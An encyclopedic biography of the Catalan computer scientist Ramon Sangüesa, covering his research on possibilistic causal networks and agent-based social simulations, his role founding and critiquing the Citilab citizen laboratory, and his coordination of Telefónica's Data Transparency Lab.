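# Ramon Sangüesa: computer scientist, co-founder of Citilab and writer on the ethics of AI

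## University career and research in artificial intelligence, 1989–2009

Ramon Sangüesa (born 1961) is a Catalan computer scientist who earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence (AI) at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona and taught there for about twenty years. He was one of three founders of Citilab, a citizen laboratory near Barcelona, and later coordinated the Data Transparency Lab, a research initiative on the use of personal data. People read him on AI chiefly for his writing on whether those who live with automated systems can see how the systems work and help design them. He took up these questions after two decades as an engineer, writing learning algorithms and simulating artificial societies.

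### Training and posts

Most dates for Sangüesa's early career come from a single document, the *Curriculum Vitae* he wrote around 2011. He graduated in computing from UPC in 1989 and began teaching at the University of Lleida the next year, gaining tenure there in 1992. He taught at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona from 1992 to 1994, then returned to UPC. He also coordinated the computing curriculum at both Lleida and Rovira i Virgili. In 1997 he completed both his doctorate in AI, summa cum laude, and a master's in science communication at Pompeu Fabra University, also in Barcelona.

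The CV is the only source for his posts in Lleida and Tarragona and for the years of his degrees. CCCB Lab's *Ramon Sangüesa*, a short biography from Barcelona's Centre for Contemporary Culture, confirms the doctorate, the master's and the twenty years at UPC. The CV lists a tenured post in one of UPC's technical schools for 1994–1997 and a tenured associate professorship in the Software Department from 2000, but no UPC post in between. His 1998 articles nevertheless carry a UPC address.

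While teaching, Sangüesa was also a founding member of the Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1994 and its vice-president until 1997. From November 2000 to November 2006 he was vice-dean for innovation and industrial relations at UPC's Barcelona computing school. Sangüesa himself is the only source for these positions. His work at i2CAT, the foundation behind Catalonia's part in the Internet2 research network, is better supported. He describes himself as a founder, researcher and coordinator of applications there from 1999 to 2006, and CCCB Lab names him as its director of application development from the start.

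### Learning causal networks without probability

Machine learning means building a system by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In his doctoral years, Sangüesa was interested in causal networks, which are graphs whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. *Learning causal networks from data* (1997), which he wrote with Ulises Cortés, a UPC colleague and his co-author throughout this work, uses a car as an example. Battery, fuel and motor each have an arrow to "start", and "start" has an arrow to "move". In the most common version, the Bayesian network, every node also has a table of probabilities that depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The car moves with probability 0.75 if it starts and 0.05 if it does not. Once we know whether the car started, the state of the battery adds nothing to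 our guess about whether it moves, so a few small tables can replace one enormous table of every combination.

Experts can draw such graphs by hand, but slowly, and Sangüesa and Cortés point out that experts are much better at naming relations between variables than at estimating probabilities. So researchers had begun to recover the graphs from data. Some methods scored whole graphs by how well they fitted the data. Sangüesa and Cortés thought these tended to add arrows for very weak dependencies and produce graphs that people could hardly read. Other methods tested which variables were independent of which, but needed a lot of data to do so reliably. Hybrid methods tried to combine the two.

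Nearly all of this work used probability. In *Possibilistic conditional independence*, Sangüesa, Cabós and Cortés (1998) argued that probability is unsuitable for some kinds of uncertainty. For example, readings may come from several sensors with unknown failure rates, or a symptom may point to more than one fault at the same time. The three researchers used possibility theory for such imprecise or ambiguous data.

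A possibility distribution assigns each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. At least one outcome has degree 1, and the degrees need not sum to 1. For tomorrow's weather, sunny might have degree 1, cloudy 0.7 and rain 0.2. The possibility of a set of outcomes is the highest degree in the set, so "not sunny" has possibility 0.7. The necessity of an outcome is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite, so "sunny" has necessity 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. "Cloudy" has necessity 0, because its opposite includes sunny, which is fully possible. A forecaster who knows nothing can give all three outcomes degree 1, which makes each fully possible and gives each necessity 0. Using probability, the same forecaster would probably assign one third to each, just as someone would who knew that the three were equally frequent.

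To learn a network from such distributions one needs a test of whether two variables depend on each other. Sangüesa and Cortés compare the distribution of X before and after learning the value of Y: the more it shifts, the stronger the dependence. They ignore shifts below a threshold α as noise, add up the rest, weight each sum by how possible that value of Y is, and average over the values of Y. (The printed formula has the inequality on α the wrong way round, keeping the small shifts; their prose makes the intention plain.)

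Suppose a barometer can read "high", with possibility 1, or "low", with possibility 0.7. The degrees for sunny, cloudy and rain are 1, 0.5 and 0.2 after "high", and 0.2, 1 and 0.2 after "low". With a threshold α of 0.25, "high" contributes nothing, because it only lowers cloudy by 0.2. "Low" shifts sunny by 0.8 and cloudy by 0.3, for a total of 1.1, which is weighted to 0.77. The average over the two readings is 0.385, and a second threshold, γ, determines whether that counts as dependence. Earlier definitions gave only a yes or a no, and one stray value could change a yes to a no. With a graded measure, a program can rank candidate links by strength.

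The second ingredient is a measure of how vague a distribution is, which possibility theory calls non-specificity. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that are at least as possible as a given level, averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. In the weather example, three outcomes meet the threshold up to level 0.2, two from there to 0.7, and one above that, which gives about 0.82 bits. Total ignorance about three outcomes gives 1.58 bits, and certainty gives 0.

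Sangüesa and Cortés combined the two in an algorithm called HCS, a variation on earlier work by Juan Huete and Luis de Campos in Granada. For each variable, HCS collects all the others that depend on it and drops those connected to it only through a third variable, which leaves its direct causes and effects. Independence tests can settle the direction of only some of the arrows. The chains A→B→C and A←B←C and the fork A←B→C all imply the same independences, so these tests cannot tell them apart. HCS therefore tries a doubtful link in both directions and keeps the one that leaves the graph less vague. Finally, it merges the small graphs around each variable into one and reports failure if any two variables have more than one path between them.

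That last restriction is severe, and the 1998 article introduces a second algorithm, POSSCAUSE, that removes it. POSSCAUSE finds and orients the neighbourhood of every variable in parallel, merges the neighbourhoods, and fails only if the arrows form a cycle. The closest competing method, from Gebhardt and Kruse's *Learning Possibilistic Networks from Data* (1995), had already reconstructed a network of 22 nodes and 22 arcs. It searched directly for the least vague network, without a separate stage of dependence tests.

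Sangüesa and colleagues tested the HCS algorithm on a small standard example with five variables and 100 cases. The number of incorrect links averaged close to four with each of three methods for turning frequencies into possibilities. This is a poor result, since the graphs HCS can recover have at most four links on five nodes, but the average seems to include both good and bad threshold settings. When an expert supplied the order of the variables or some known dependencies, HCS recovered the graph exactly.

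Sangüesa and colleagues tested POSSCAUSE on ALARM, a well-known database of 20,000 cases generated from a network about emergencies under anaesthesia, and compared the result with that of K2, a leading probabilistic method. Spurious links disappeared quickly as the number of cases grew, but some true links were missing at every sample size. The researchers suspected that converting probabilities to possibilities had lost the evidence for them. They called the performance "acceptable", noting that K2, unlike POSSCAUSE, is given the order of the variables in advance.

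The argument for using possibility theory was that it copes better with imprecise data, but the evidence for this is thin. The 1997 article states that the possibilistic version of HCS was more robust to imprecision than the probabilistic one, but gives no figures. The 1998 article still describes experiments on noisier data as work in progress. In its closing discussion, Sangüesa and colleagues also address the word "causal" in the title, writing that researchers were too quick to treat any network of dependencies as a network of causes. Choosing an arrow's direction to make the graph least vague is a reasonable rule, but it does not show that the arrow runs from cause to effect.

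Sangüesa continued to work on the subject for a few years. *New perspectives on Causal Networks*, which he wrote with Cortés, introduces papers from a 1998 workshop that they felt the field needed. He also co-supervised Josep Roure's thesis on learning Bayesian networks, which Roure finished in 2004. By then, most of Sangüesa's own research was about something else.

### Reputation, conventions and the shape of networks

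From about 1999, Sangüesa worked with graphs whose nodes represented people or programs acting for them. In AI, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them to reach goals, and a multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents. At i2CAT, his group built a multi-agent system called the Collaboratory for the project's researchers. Its agents recommended documents and looked for colleagues who knew about a given topic.

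People looking for an expert need some idea of how good that expert is. *Extracting Reputation in Multi Agent Systems by Means of Social Network Topology* (2002), by Josep Pujol, Sangüesa and Jordi Delgado, proposed inferring a person's reputation from their position in the social network, without ratings. Users are usually asked to rate each answer they receive, but they tire of doing so. Pujol was Sangüesa's doctoral student and is the first author of all three studies that follow; Delgado taught in the same faculty.

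They tried the idea on their own colleagues. A program searched the personal web pages of the 139 members of UPC's Software Department and linked one person to another when the first person's pages gave the second's e-mail address, mentioned their name or contained the same files as their pages. The NodeRanking algorithm then sent a random walker through the network. Every node starts with equal authority and passes part of it along its outgoing links when the walker visits. At each node, the walker may restart elsewhere, with probability 1 divided by one more than the number of outgoing links. It therefore always restarts after reaching a node with no outgoing links, and does so one time in ten at a node with nine.

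Google's PageRank works on almost the same principle as NodeRanking, but it uses a fixed restart probability, usually 0.15, and requires a table of the whole network. NodeRanking requires only local information about each node's links. Pujol and colleagues compared the algorithms' rankings with the citation counts of 34 randomly chosen members. NodeRanking's order correlated with the citation order at 0.687, against 0.535 for the better of two versions of PageRank and 0.412 for the better version of HITS, another web-ranking algorithm. Excluding self-citations lowered all the correlations, but NodeRanking's was still the highest.

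The comparison covered only 34 people, so much of the 0.15 gap between the two correlations could be due to chance. Pujol and colleagues also observe that PageRank would do equally well if its restart probability were raised to about 0.53, the average in NodeRanking. The gain in accuracy therefore came from restarting more often in a network full of dead ends. NodeRanking's main advantage was that it worked without a central map of the network, which matters when each agent sees only its own part. Citations are also a limited test of trust, because they measure how well known a scientist is rather than how reliable their advice is.

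Sangüesa next studied how a group of agents settles on a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, when nobody imposes one. Delgado (2002) had argued in *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks* that earlier models were too simple because their agents met either everybody or only their nearest neighbours. Delgado, Pujol and Sangüesa followed this up in 2003 with an article on networks in which a few members have very many links. Pujol, Delgado and colleagues (2005) then took up a harder question in *The Role of Clustering on the Emergence of Efficient Social Conventions*, which was whether a group will find the convention that is better for everyone, if there is one.

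In their simulation, 1,000 agents with an average of ten neighbours each choose between actions A and B. Two agents that both play B get 1 each, two that both play A get α each, where α is at least 1, and two that play different actions lose 1 each. At every step, a randomly chosen agent plays one of its neighbours, and each of the two then switches if the other action has earned it more over the games it remembers. A run ends when all agents play the same action. Pujol and colleagues varied α, the share of agents that start with B, and the network, and ran each setting 20 times.

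The network affected the outcome through its clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. The table gives the starting share of B-players above which the group ended up with B.

| Network | Clustering | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.666 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Small-world (regular, with some links rewired at random) | 0.492 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
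| Scale-free (a few agents with very many links) | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

When the two conventions are equally good, the majority wins on every network. When convention A has twice the payoff of the other, a minority of A-players somewhat above 5% can convert a regular network, but they need to be about 40% to convert a scale-free one. This is probably because the few A-players in a clustered network mostly meet each other and collect the higher payoff. In an unclustered network, an agent's neighbours are a fair sample of the population, so a small minority keeps meeting agents who follow the other convention.

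Pujol and colleagues also modelled imitation by adding a chance that both agents would copy B after any meeting in which either played it. At a chance of 0.1, the clustered networks still reached A when its payoff was double. At 0.4, they adopted B regardless of the starting shares, whereas the unclustered networks still reached A if fewer than a quarter of the agents began with B. Clustering thus helps a community adopt a useful novelty, but when imitation is likely enough, it also makes the community more likely to adopt one that is merely catchy. It is uncertain whether this applies to human groups, partly because many real networks have both strong clustering and a few very well-connected members, a combination that none of the four test networks had. The main finding has some independent support from *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2010), which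 used a different, evolutionary model and also found that clustering helps groups reach efficient outcomes.

The work described above takes the network as given. In *How Can Social Networks Ever Become Complex*, Pujol, Flache and colleagues (2005) tried to explain how it forms. Andreas Flache, at the University of Groningen, contributed social exchange theory, which treats relationships as trades of help. The standard explanation for networks with a few giant hubs was that newcomers link to whoever already has the most links. Pujol and colleagues objected that newcomers would need to know how many links everyone has, which people hardly ever do.

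Their agents, numbering up to 10,000, start out knowing no one. Each has a fixed attractiveness between 0.05 and 0.95, which can be read as expertise, and learns about others only by trading with them or hearing about them from a trading partner. An agent gains B for each unit of help it receives and loses E for each unit it gives. Experts give more than they receive. For example, an agent of attractiveness 0.8 that trades with one of 0.4 receives 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 units of help and gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it benefits only if E is less than a sixth of B. Two equally attractive agents both benefit whenever E is less than B.

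After 100 rounds, the shape of the network depended mostly on the ratio of cost to benefit. At ratios from 0 to about 3/16, all agents sought out the same few experts, who accepted until they had no time left, forming a dense core with a sparse fringe. Between about 4/16 and 7/16, experts began to turn weaker partners away, and the number of links per agent followed a power law, with a few giant hubs, as physicists had found in many real networks. From 8/16 upwards, agents dealt only with their near equals, and the hubs disappeared. So agents with local knowledge and selfish aims can produce the power-law pattern that earlier models had obtained by assuming global knowledge.

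The model has two limits. Its agents never cheat for gain, a simplification that Pujol and colleagues meant to remove later. Its networks also have low clustering, between 0.017 and 0.065 at 10,000 agents, although Pujol and colleagues present it as realistic. This improves on the standard hub model's 0.004 but is well below the 0.59 to 0.79 quoted in the conventions paper of the same year for real collaborations among film actors, mathematicians and neuroscientists.

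Pujol completed his thesis on artificial societies in 2006. With another doctoral student, Isaac Chao, Sangüesa applied related ideas to computing grids, in which agents share out jobs among many machines. Their last joint article appeared in 2009. By then his interests had moved again. In the personal statement that opens his CV, Sangüesa credits Herbert Simon, the American economist and AI pioneer, with drawing him "slowly from technology to organization and design". He describes simulating agents as a way to study how collaboration and innovation arise in networks, and says it brought him into contact with economists, sociologists and designers.

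Sangüesa wrote this account after several years at Citilab, and it makes his career look more direct than it may have felt at the time. The 1997 survey with Cortés does discuss Simon, but for his technical work on the ordering of causes. Sangüesa's later appointments fit the account better. From 2007 to 2009 he was a visiting scholar at Columbia University in New York, at a centre for the study of organisational innovation in the sociology department. In 2008 he also became a senior fellow at the Ontario College of Art and Design in Toronto.

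## Citilab and the citizen laboratory, 1998–2015

Citilab, in the town of Cornellà de Llobregat on the edge of Barcelona, is a citizen laboratory, a public place where residents, researchers and others develop and test technology or services together. Sangüesa co-wrote a proposal for it in 1998, while he was still publishing on causal networks, and directed its innovation work from 2007 to 2010. He had spent years simulating how groups collaborate, and at Citilab he could try it with people.

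### From proposal to building

In his CV, Sangüesa calls himself one of three founders of Citilab but does not name the other two. They were probably Artur Serra and V. Badenes, who wrote the 1998 proposal with him. Its title, *Can Suris, un laboratori ciutadà*, refers to an old factory in Cornellà. Serra, an anthropologist, studied the computer scientists of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1990 to 1993, according to a profile by ESSI, a European social innovation organisation. He also co-founded i2CAT, where Sangüesa coordinated applications.

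Citilab opened nine years after it was proposed. LABoral's *Citilab-Cornellà*, a page from an art centre in northern Spain, dates the initiative to 1997. According to ESSI's profile, Serra designed Citilab in 2002, and Sangüesa's CV lists work on the project in 1998 and again from 2004 to 2007. Most likely the founders had the idea early and returned to it when there was money. The CV lists the Spanish Industry Ministry's Plan Avanza, a programme for the information society, as the project's backer. A grant from the European Regional Development Fund helped turn the factory into a laboratory, according to Barcelona City Council's *About Laia Sánchez*, which profiles the head of Citilab's Social Media Lab.

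Citilab probably opened on 23 November 2007. Punt TIC (2017), a Catalan government network of public computing centres, gives that date, and its *15th anniversary of Citilab* (2022) announced a party for 23 November 2022. Sangüesa gives September 2007.

Sangüesa was Citilab's director of innovation from October 2007 to September 2010, while keeping his post at UPC. He coordinated all of Citilab's innovation activities and designed new methods for them. Besides the projects described below, he led one on how people organise their own learning in groups and another, *Ciudad Percibida* ("Perceived City"), on how urban space, digital technology and collaborative organisations affect innovation in cities. The Industry Ministry funded both, according to his CV.

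### From a resident's need to a prototype

Sangüesa explained the thinking behind the model in *La tecnocultura y su democratización* (2013), the Spanish version of a 2012 Catalan article. "Technoculture" was the sociologist Salvador Giner's word for a culture that automates its decisions by computer. Sangüesa's examples include financial firms' systems, which make tiny decisions every millisecond, and the simulations that governments consult on climate change.

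Sangüesa borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg between strategic participants, who shape a technology as it develops, and subjugated participants, who only consume it. Feenberg hoped that public debate would let more people shape technology. Sangüesa thought debate was not enough, because people can also use digital tools to make things. In open-source software, for example, programmers earn a say in a project by doing good work on it. He concluded that democratising technology means increasing people's agency, by which he meant their capacity to design digital systems critically.

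Sangüesa admits that requiring people to become competent before they can decide is a hard condition. It is also questionable, because a resident can have a sound opinion on whether the town hall should install cameras without knowing how to build one. He partly answers this objection by judging laboratories on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of participation (1969), which he describes as having education at the bottom and control over decisions at the top. A laboratory that teaches people to program but decides everything for them would rank near the bottom.

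In the original design, a project could begin with a resident who had a need or an idea. Staff would ask what the person wanted to do, a question that appears in both Barcelona City Council's profile and the Guangzhou Award's *Cornellà, Spain*, the town's entry for an international prize. Few newcomers know which technology might help them, so staff had to listen and work out how digital tools could meet the need. They then brought in other residents, local companies or researchers, who could contribute, learn or both.

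The group would then build a first version and use it to learn what to change. Here Sangüesa draws on Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, who held that people learn what they want to do by building tools and exploring what the tools make possible. If the result was useful, a nearby firm could sell it, the residents could start their own company, or another project could take up what the group had learned. Projects could also merge or split.

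Some projects came fairly close to this. In SporTic, teenagers from a football team learned to film their matches, direct the footage live and broadcast it on the web. In SenseTinta, residents with no knowledge of digital technology designed a digital magazine. Sangüesa concedes that both had more to do with content than with designing technology. He found it interesting to compare them with a project in which children made cartoons in Scratch, a programming language for beginners, because the children learned to program while learning to tell a story.

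A training centre could have taught some of the same skills. Sangüesa contrasts Citilab with the telecentre, a public computing centre that helps people get online and use existing technology. A telecentre starts from what people lack, whereas Citilab was meant to start from what they wanted to make. In a company's user test, people try a product and give their opinions, but the company has already chosen the problem and will choose the solution. Citilab's projects were meant to work by co-creation, in which future users help decide what a thing is and how it works.

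Sangüesa thought a citizen laboratory could easily become something less ambitious. It becomes a telecentre if it does too much introductory teaching, a laboratory for experts if only companies, hackers and research groups run the projects, and a business incubator if companies use the rooms and equipment without working with anyone else there. It can also become a living lab, a format the European Union promotes, in which public bodies and companies develop products with users in a real town or region.

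### Expolab, Breakout and UrbanLabs

Expolab applied co-creation to museum exhibitions. Sangüesa had already published an article on museums and the internet in 1997 and then run Aiguarium, an online science communication project. He co-led Expolab from 2008 to 2010, with funding from two Spanish ministries and the Tech Museum of Innovation in California. He worked on it with Irene Lapuente, a physicist and dancer who had made her career in science communication.

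In BCN Science Corner's *Entrevista a Irene Lapuente* (2017), Lapuente dates the start to 2009, when Barcelona's Centre for Contemporary Culture (CCCB) was rethinking its approach. During a stay at the Tech Museum, she and her colleagues worked on how to create an exhibition with its visitors. They broke the task into decisions that curators normally make alone. Participants in a series of workshops came up with the themes, then the exhibition modules, and then how to present them to the public. A contest followed, and finally the public and the organisers designed an exhibition together.

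Expolab differed from ordinary visitor research because its early workshops let the public help choose the subject before there was a display to test. A museum that tests a nearly finished display can learn whether people understand it, but by then it is too late for them to ask for a different subject.

The contest was probably Science of the City, or an early form of it, since CCCB Lab connects that project with both the Tech Museum and Citilab. In *Irene Lapuente, comunicadora científica* (2023), Lapuente describes it as an open call for short videos about the science people saw in their city. It ran for three years and led to an exhibition in the first, a scientific publication in the second and a television programme in the third. It won several prizes, and the Spanish science foundation FECYT recognised it as good practice.

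Anyone with a camera, in any country, could respond to the call for videos, so it could reach many more people than a workshop. But each contributor had less influence, because they supplied material for an exhibition, while people at a planning workshop helped decide what kind of exhibition there would be. Sangüesa and Lapuente had a paper accepted for a conference in New Delhi on engaging users both online and offline, and were preparing a book about user-led exhibition design. Nearly everything known about how Expolab went comes from the two of them.

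Breakout, which Sangüesa led in 2009 and 2010, moved the work out of the laboratory. Coworking usually means that people with different employers share an office. Sangüesa studied how to create similar networks on the spot in public spaces, again with funding from the Industry Ministry. According to CCCB Lab, his partners were the Architectural League of New York and the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California.

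Citilab also ran UrbanLabs, which was about the city itself. According to LABoral, its aims included debating how communities take up technology for their own purposes and starting new projects in the participants' own fields. CCCB Lab lists it among the initiatives Sangüesa started, but LABoral names Enric Senabre Hidalgo as coordinator, so Sangüesa may have launched or overseen it without running it day to day. In his 2013 article, Sangüesa describes UrbanLabs as an attempt to apply the skills people had gained to actual city projects, and so give them some part in urban planning decisions.

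According to the CV, Citilab won several international prizes, including one from the Urban Land Institute. The European Commission also included it as a success story in its guide to social innovation, according to Barcelona City Council's profile. This recognition is good evidence that officials liked the idea, but much weaker evidence that residents gained skills or influence. Sangüesa's own article gives no figures for users, completed projects or costs.

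### Who decides

By the time he wrote the article, Sangüesa thought Citilab had failed on the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. It had no way to connect the skills residents acquired with decisions about the laboratory. Management chose projects in a closed process, and residents had no voice or vote on where projects and resources went. Management also planned conventionally, one year at a time, and largely in response to grants offered by the Spanish government and the EU. The grants kept money coming in but could pull Citilab away from what the people around it needed.

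Sangüesa had recently left the management team he was writing about. He describes the problem as one of Citilab's "current configuration" and does not say how much of it dated from his own three years there.

His counterexample is Medialab Prado in Madrid, which kept some control over its general themes but issued open calls for projects and collaborators, and shared leadership and decisions within each line of work. It also had a clear policy on managing participants' work as a commons, a resource that everyone may use. A laboratory could therefore share decisions before every resident became an expert designer.

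Living labs did worse. The European network had about 250 of them, and Sangüesa cites a 2010 study in which Dutilleul, Birrer and Mensink found no body representing citizens in the network's management. They concluded that users in most living labs were closer to subjugated participants than to strategic ones. Users offered ideas and feedback on a design process that others led, often with no clear recognition and no share in the results.

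Hacklabs, workshops that technology enthusiasts set up for themselves, generally gave their members far more control, but Sangüesa thought that many had lost their original political purpose. When he visited TechShop in Mountain View, California, its founder showed him two telephones with direct lines to the US Patent Office and the Department of Commerce, so that members could start patenting their inventions on the spot. He also cites research showing that open-source communities can reproduce a knowledgeable elite. This complicates his own argument, because if skill earns people a say, the most skilled newcomers start with the most power, and in a public laboratory they are unlikely to be the residents who most need it.

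Sangüesa's former colleagues drew the boundaries differently. In the same journal issue, *Metodología de innovación con ciudadanos por el CitiLab de Cornellà* (Galaso, 2013) described Citilab's method as that of a living lab, an "ecosystem" in which all the actors design together. Artur Serra also discussed living labs and citizen labs together, and was more concerned with whether they could spread to other countries and what place they would have in "smart cities". Citilab now belongs to the European Network of Living Labs (ENoLL), whose member profile, *Citilab Cornellà*, still describes it as a mixture of training centre, research centre and incubator. Those are three of the things Sangüesa feared a citizen laboratory might shrink into, although a place that combines them has not necessarily become any one of them.

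Later researchers still ask his question about power. Travieso-Rodríguez, Hernández-Martín and colleagues cite his article in *Los laboratorios ciudadanos en el ámbito educativo* (2026), a study of Spanish citizen laboratories in education. They distinguish these laboratories from citizen science, in which members of the public mostly collect data for projects that scientists have already set up. They also place laboratories between two poles, technocratic and community. At the technocratic pole, participants supply data or check prototypes but cannot define the problem, and the organisers value what they can measure and scale up. At the community pole, residents, teachers and students take part in every phase, including choosing the problem.

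There is less research on what the laboratories achieve. Iván Cuesta, who examined Citilab and four other Spanish laboratories in a 2024 undergraduate thesis, notes that some radical ideas from citizens' movements became part of urban policy, but that hardly anyone in Spain had studied the wider effects. Travieso-Rodríguez and colleagues write that the laboratories ultimately aim to improve people's quality of life and their participation in public decisions. To find out whether a laboratory does this, researchers would have to follow its participants after they leave and compare them with similar people who never attended.

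### Second thoughts about labs

Sangüesa returned to the subject in 2016 with a short and much funnier essay, *Is Lab All There Is?*. Its opening paragraph consists almost entirely of the names of labs, from FabLab to GovLab. He thought the word had become a badge that any institution could give itself, and he included the people behind Citilab in this criticism, writing, "We were very Californian back then."

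By "Californian" he means the style of design consultancies such as IDEO, whose version of co-creation he calls exploitative. Its first wave led some people to think that a lab was a room with sticky notes. A more academic wave followed, which took more interest in prototypes and drew more on anthropology and sociology. But he jokes that eight out of ten prototypes he saw in those years were made of wire and modelling clay and showed a network of people growing around the project. The makers assumed that this community would appear because they had drawn it.

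Often it did not, because some projects did not know how to attract people or treat them with respect, and others lacked the money or staff to take a prototype to the community and then into production. His earlier article made a different complaint, that residents came and learned but had no vote. Giving residents a vote would not have helped these projects, since many residents never came at all.

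Sangüesa takes up a suggestion by Antonio Lafuente, a Spanish writer on the commons, to think of kitchens instead of laboratories. Innovation in home cooking happens in many places at once, with few celebrities and little help from institutions. Sangüesa also knew celebrity cooking, having worked with the chef Ferran Adrià and Columbia University. He is only half convinced by the new word, and points out that Google's X laboratory already had a design "kitchen".

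A reader from the Basque group ColaBoraBora objected in the comments that people who believe in labs should stop abandoning their words whenever the market adopts them. He argued that they should stay put, open up the laboratories and take them into the street. Sangüesa does not really disagree, since he also wants to keep the model's potential and find ways to nurture and fund it. In any case, changing the name would not fix the lack of staff and money.

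### After Citilab

Sangüesa left Citilab believing that people wanted to make things together but did not need a special building for it. In his CV he describes a new plan to use existing places, such as campuses, museums and squares, along with existing online groups. He called his subject metadesign, by which he meant helping groups to design their own ways of designing. Lapuente gives the example of pupils learning to design their own school lessons, which a teacher would normally design for them.

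The two founded a company, La Mandarina de Newton ("Newton's Mandarin"), in 2010. It took its name from a blog Lapuente had kept while she was head of communications at the Catalan Institute of Palaeontology. They also started CoCreating Cultures, a platform for collaborative design in science, technology and art, with support from the CCCB and other institutions. The company began with science communication, participation and design methods, and ran metadesign workshops for cultural managers at the CCCB. By 2017 Lapuente was its sole head, with a team of five. It was still operating in 2023, with three people, and had turned towards teenagers and adults because so many others were offering science activities for children.

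From 2010 to 2012, Sangüesa was also an investigator on a project with Cornell University and Parsons School of Design, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that studied design collaborations as systems of people and technology. A CCCB biography updated in October 2015 still lists his affiliations with Columbia and with the Ontario College of Art and Design, where he belonged to the Strategic Innovation Lab.

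By then he was also the founder and director of equipocafeína, a platform for research and communication. His other projects included a protocol for research across disciplines, developed with the Barcelona art centre Hangar, and Laboratorios Comunes de Creación, with Casa Tres Patios in Colombia. He had also begun coordinating the Data Transparency Lab.

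## Data and algorithmic transparency, 2014–2018

### The Data Transparency Lab

The Data Transparency Lab paid university researchers to build tools that show people what online services do with their personal data. It began at Telefónica's research centre in Barcelona in 2014, and Sangüesa was coordinating it by October 2015. Its aim was narrower than his at Citilab, where he had wanted residents to design technology themselves.

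Telefónica, MIT and Mozilla appear in every list of the Data Transparency Lab's founders. *300,000 euro funding, 6 projects* (2015), a post on Telefónica's Think Big blog, adds the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes open data. In *Telefónica I+D champions the Data Transparency Lab*, Telefónica's Chema Alonso also includes a centre at the University of Surrey. By late 2017, the American telecoms company AT&T and the French research institute INRIA had joined, and Telefónica no longer named the Open Data Institute as a partner.

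At the lab's opening event, Pablo Rodríguez of Telefónica said that travel websites quoted different prices to Mac and PC users (Alonso, *The kickoff of the Data Transparency Lab*). Shoppers cannot discover this alone, because each sees only one price. One of the lab's early tools, Sheriff, therefore checked whether online shops charged different prices to different IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Telefónica's researchers developed it with Carlos III University in Madrid and UPC, Sangüesa's old university.

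The lab did most of its work through grants. Each was worth up to €50,000 and supported a lead researcher and at least one doctoral student or postdoc for about a year. According to Alonso's *Data Transparency Lab Call For Proposals*, applicants described their idea in three pages, and winners only had to acknowledge the funding and present their results at the annual workshop. More than 60 groups applied in 2015, and six won. In 2017, the lab funded six more projects from 45 applications in 18 countries. By then it had invested over €1 million, according to Telefónica's *The Data Transparency Lab strengthens its work on data transparency* (2017).

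The first grants were mostly about tracking. Carnegie Mellon researchers planned a tool to show people which companies had tracked them on which web pages, and what those companies might have inferred about their interests. A Princeton group proposed a monthly privacy census of a million websites. By 2017 some of the money was going to work on algorithms, including FA*IR, a search tool that the Data Transparency Lab (2017) funded at the Technical University of Berlin and two partner institutes. Recruiters rarely read a whole list of candidates, so they may not see a group whose members all rank slightly too low. FA*IR reorders the results so that a protected group keeps a minimum share at each point down the list. It went beyond transparency by changing the ranking as well as exposing a problem with it.

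Sangüesa coordinated the lab and spoke for it in public, but others led the scientific selection. Nikolaos Laoutaris, the lab's chief scientist, chaired the research committee with an outside academic in both years. In Telefónica's *Expertos de todo el mundo debaten sobre privacidad y transparencia de datos* (2017), Sangüesa says that the lab's tools empower users to demand the kind of data management they want. How much power this gives users depends on whether anyone has to heed their demands.

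### What one tool showed a Facebook user

The Facebook Data Valuation Tool (FDVT) was among the first six projects. Ángel and Rubén Cuevas built it at Carlos III University with the doctoral student José González, using money from the lab and the EU. A user installed it in a web browser and entered a few details, including age, gender, country and relationship status. The tool looked up what advertisers had recently paid to reach people with that profile, per thousand views and per click. As the user browsed Facebook, it counted the advertisements and clicks and added up their value.

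If prices were €2 per thousand views and €0.30 per click, a session with 50 advertisements and one click would be worth €0.10 for the views and €0.30 for the click, or €0.40 in all. The FDVT Team lists running totals for the session, the day, the last 7 and 30 days, and the time since installation. Users could see that they earned Facebook money even without clicking. They could also learn that their price depended on who they were. In *New tool to show advertising revenue generated by each Facebook user* (2016), the developers valued the average user in Spain at roughly half as much as one in the United States.

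The total was only an estimate, because the tool had no data on what each advertiser had paid and used typical prices for a broad profile instead. It may also have counted some advertisements twice, since advertisers usually pay either for views or for clicks. Few people used the tool. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (2018) reports just over 7,000 installations in two years, although these users gave researchers a rare record of the advertisements Facebook was delivering. More importantly, users who learned they were worth €0.40 still did not know why they had been shown a particular advertisement, and had no way to claim a share of the money.

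Telefónica had commercial reasons to support such tools. Its managers worried that users would lose trust in the web, and in its 2017 release the firm called data the most important asset companies have. The lab was meant to make the trade in personal data more open, and its sponsors expected that trade to continue.

In Telefónica's *Transparency and data privacy to debate in DTL 2017* (2017), Sangüesa announces that Barcelona will be the permanent home of the lab's annual conference, which had previously been held at MIT and Columbia. The lab seems to have declined soon afterwards. Its chief scientist, Nikolaos Laoutaris, has been at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid since December 2018, according to MyData, and now leads a research group there with similar aims. A biography of Sangüesa in Barcelona Metròpolis, updated in January 2019, mentions his new post at the design school Elisava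 but not the lab. It is unclear exactly when or why the partners stopped funding the lab.

### From data to automated decisions

At a session on transparency in AI at the 2017 conference, Paolo Ciuccarelli, a design professor from Milan, called for simple explanations of algorithms. In his 2018 essay *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic transparency: "it's complicated"*, Sangüesa explained why these are so hard to provide. He wrote it for *BiD*, a library and information science journal at the University of Barcelona.

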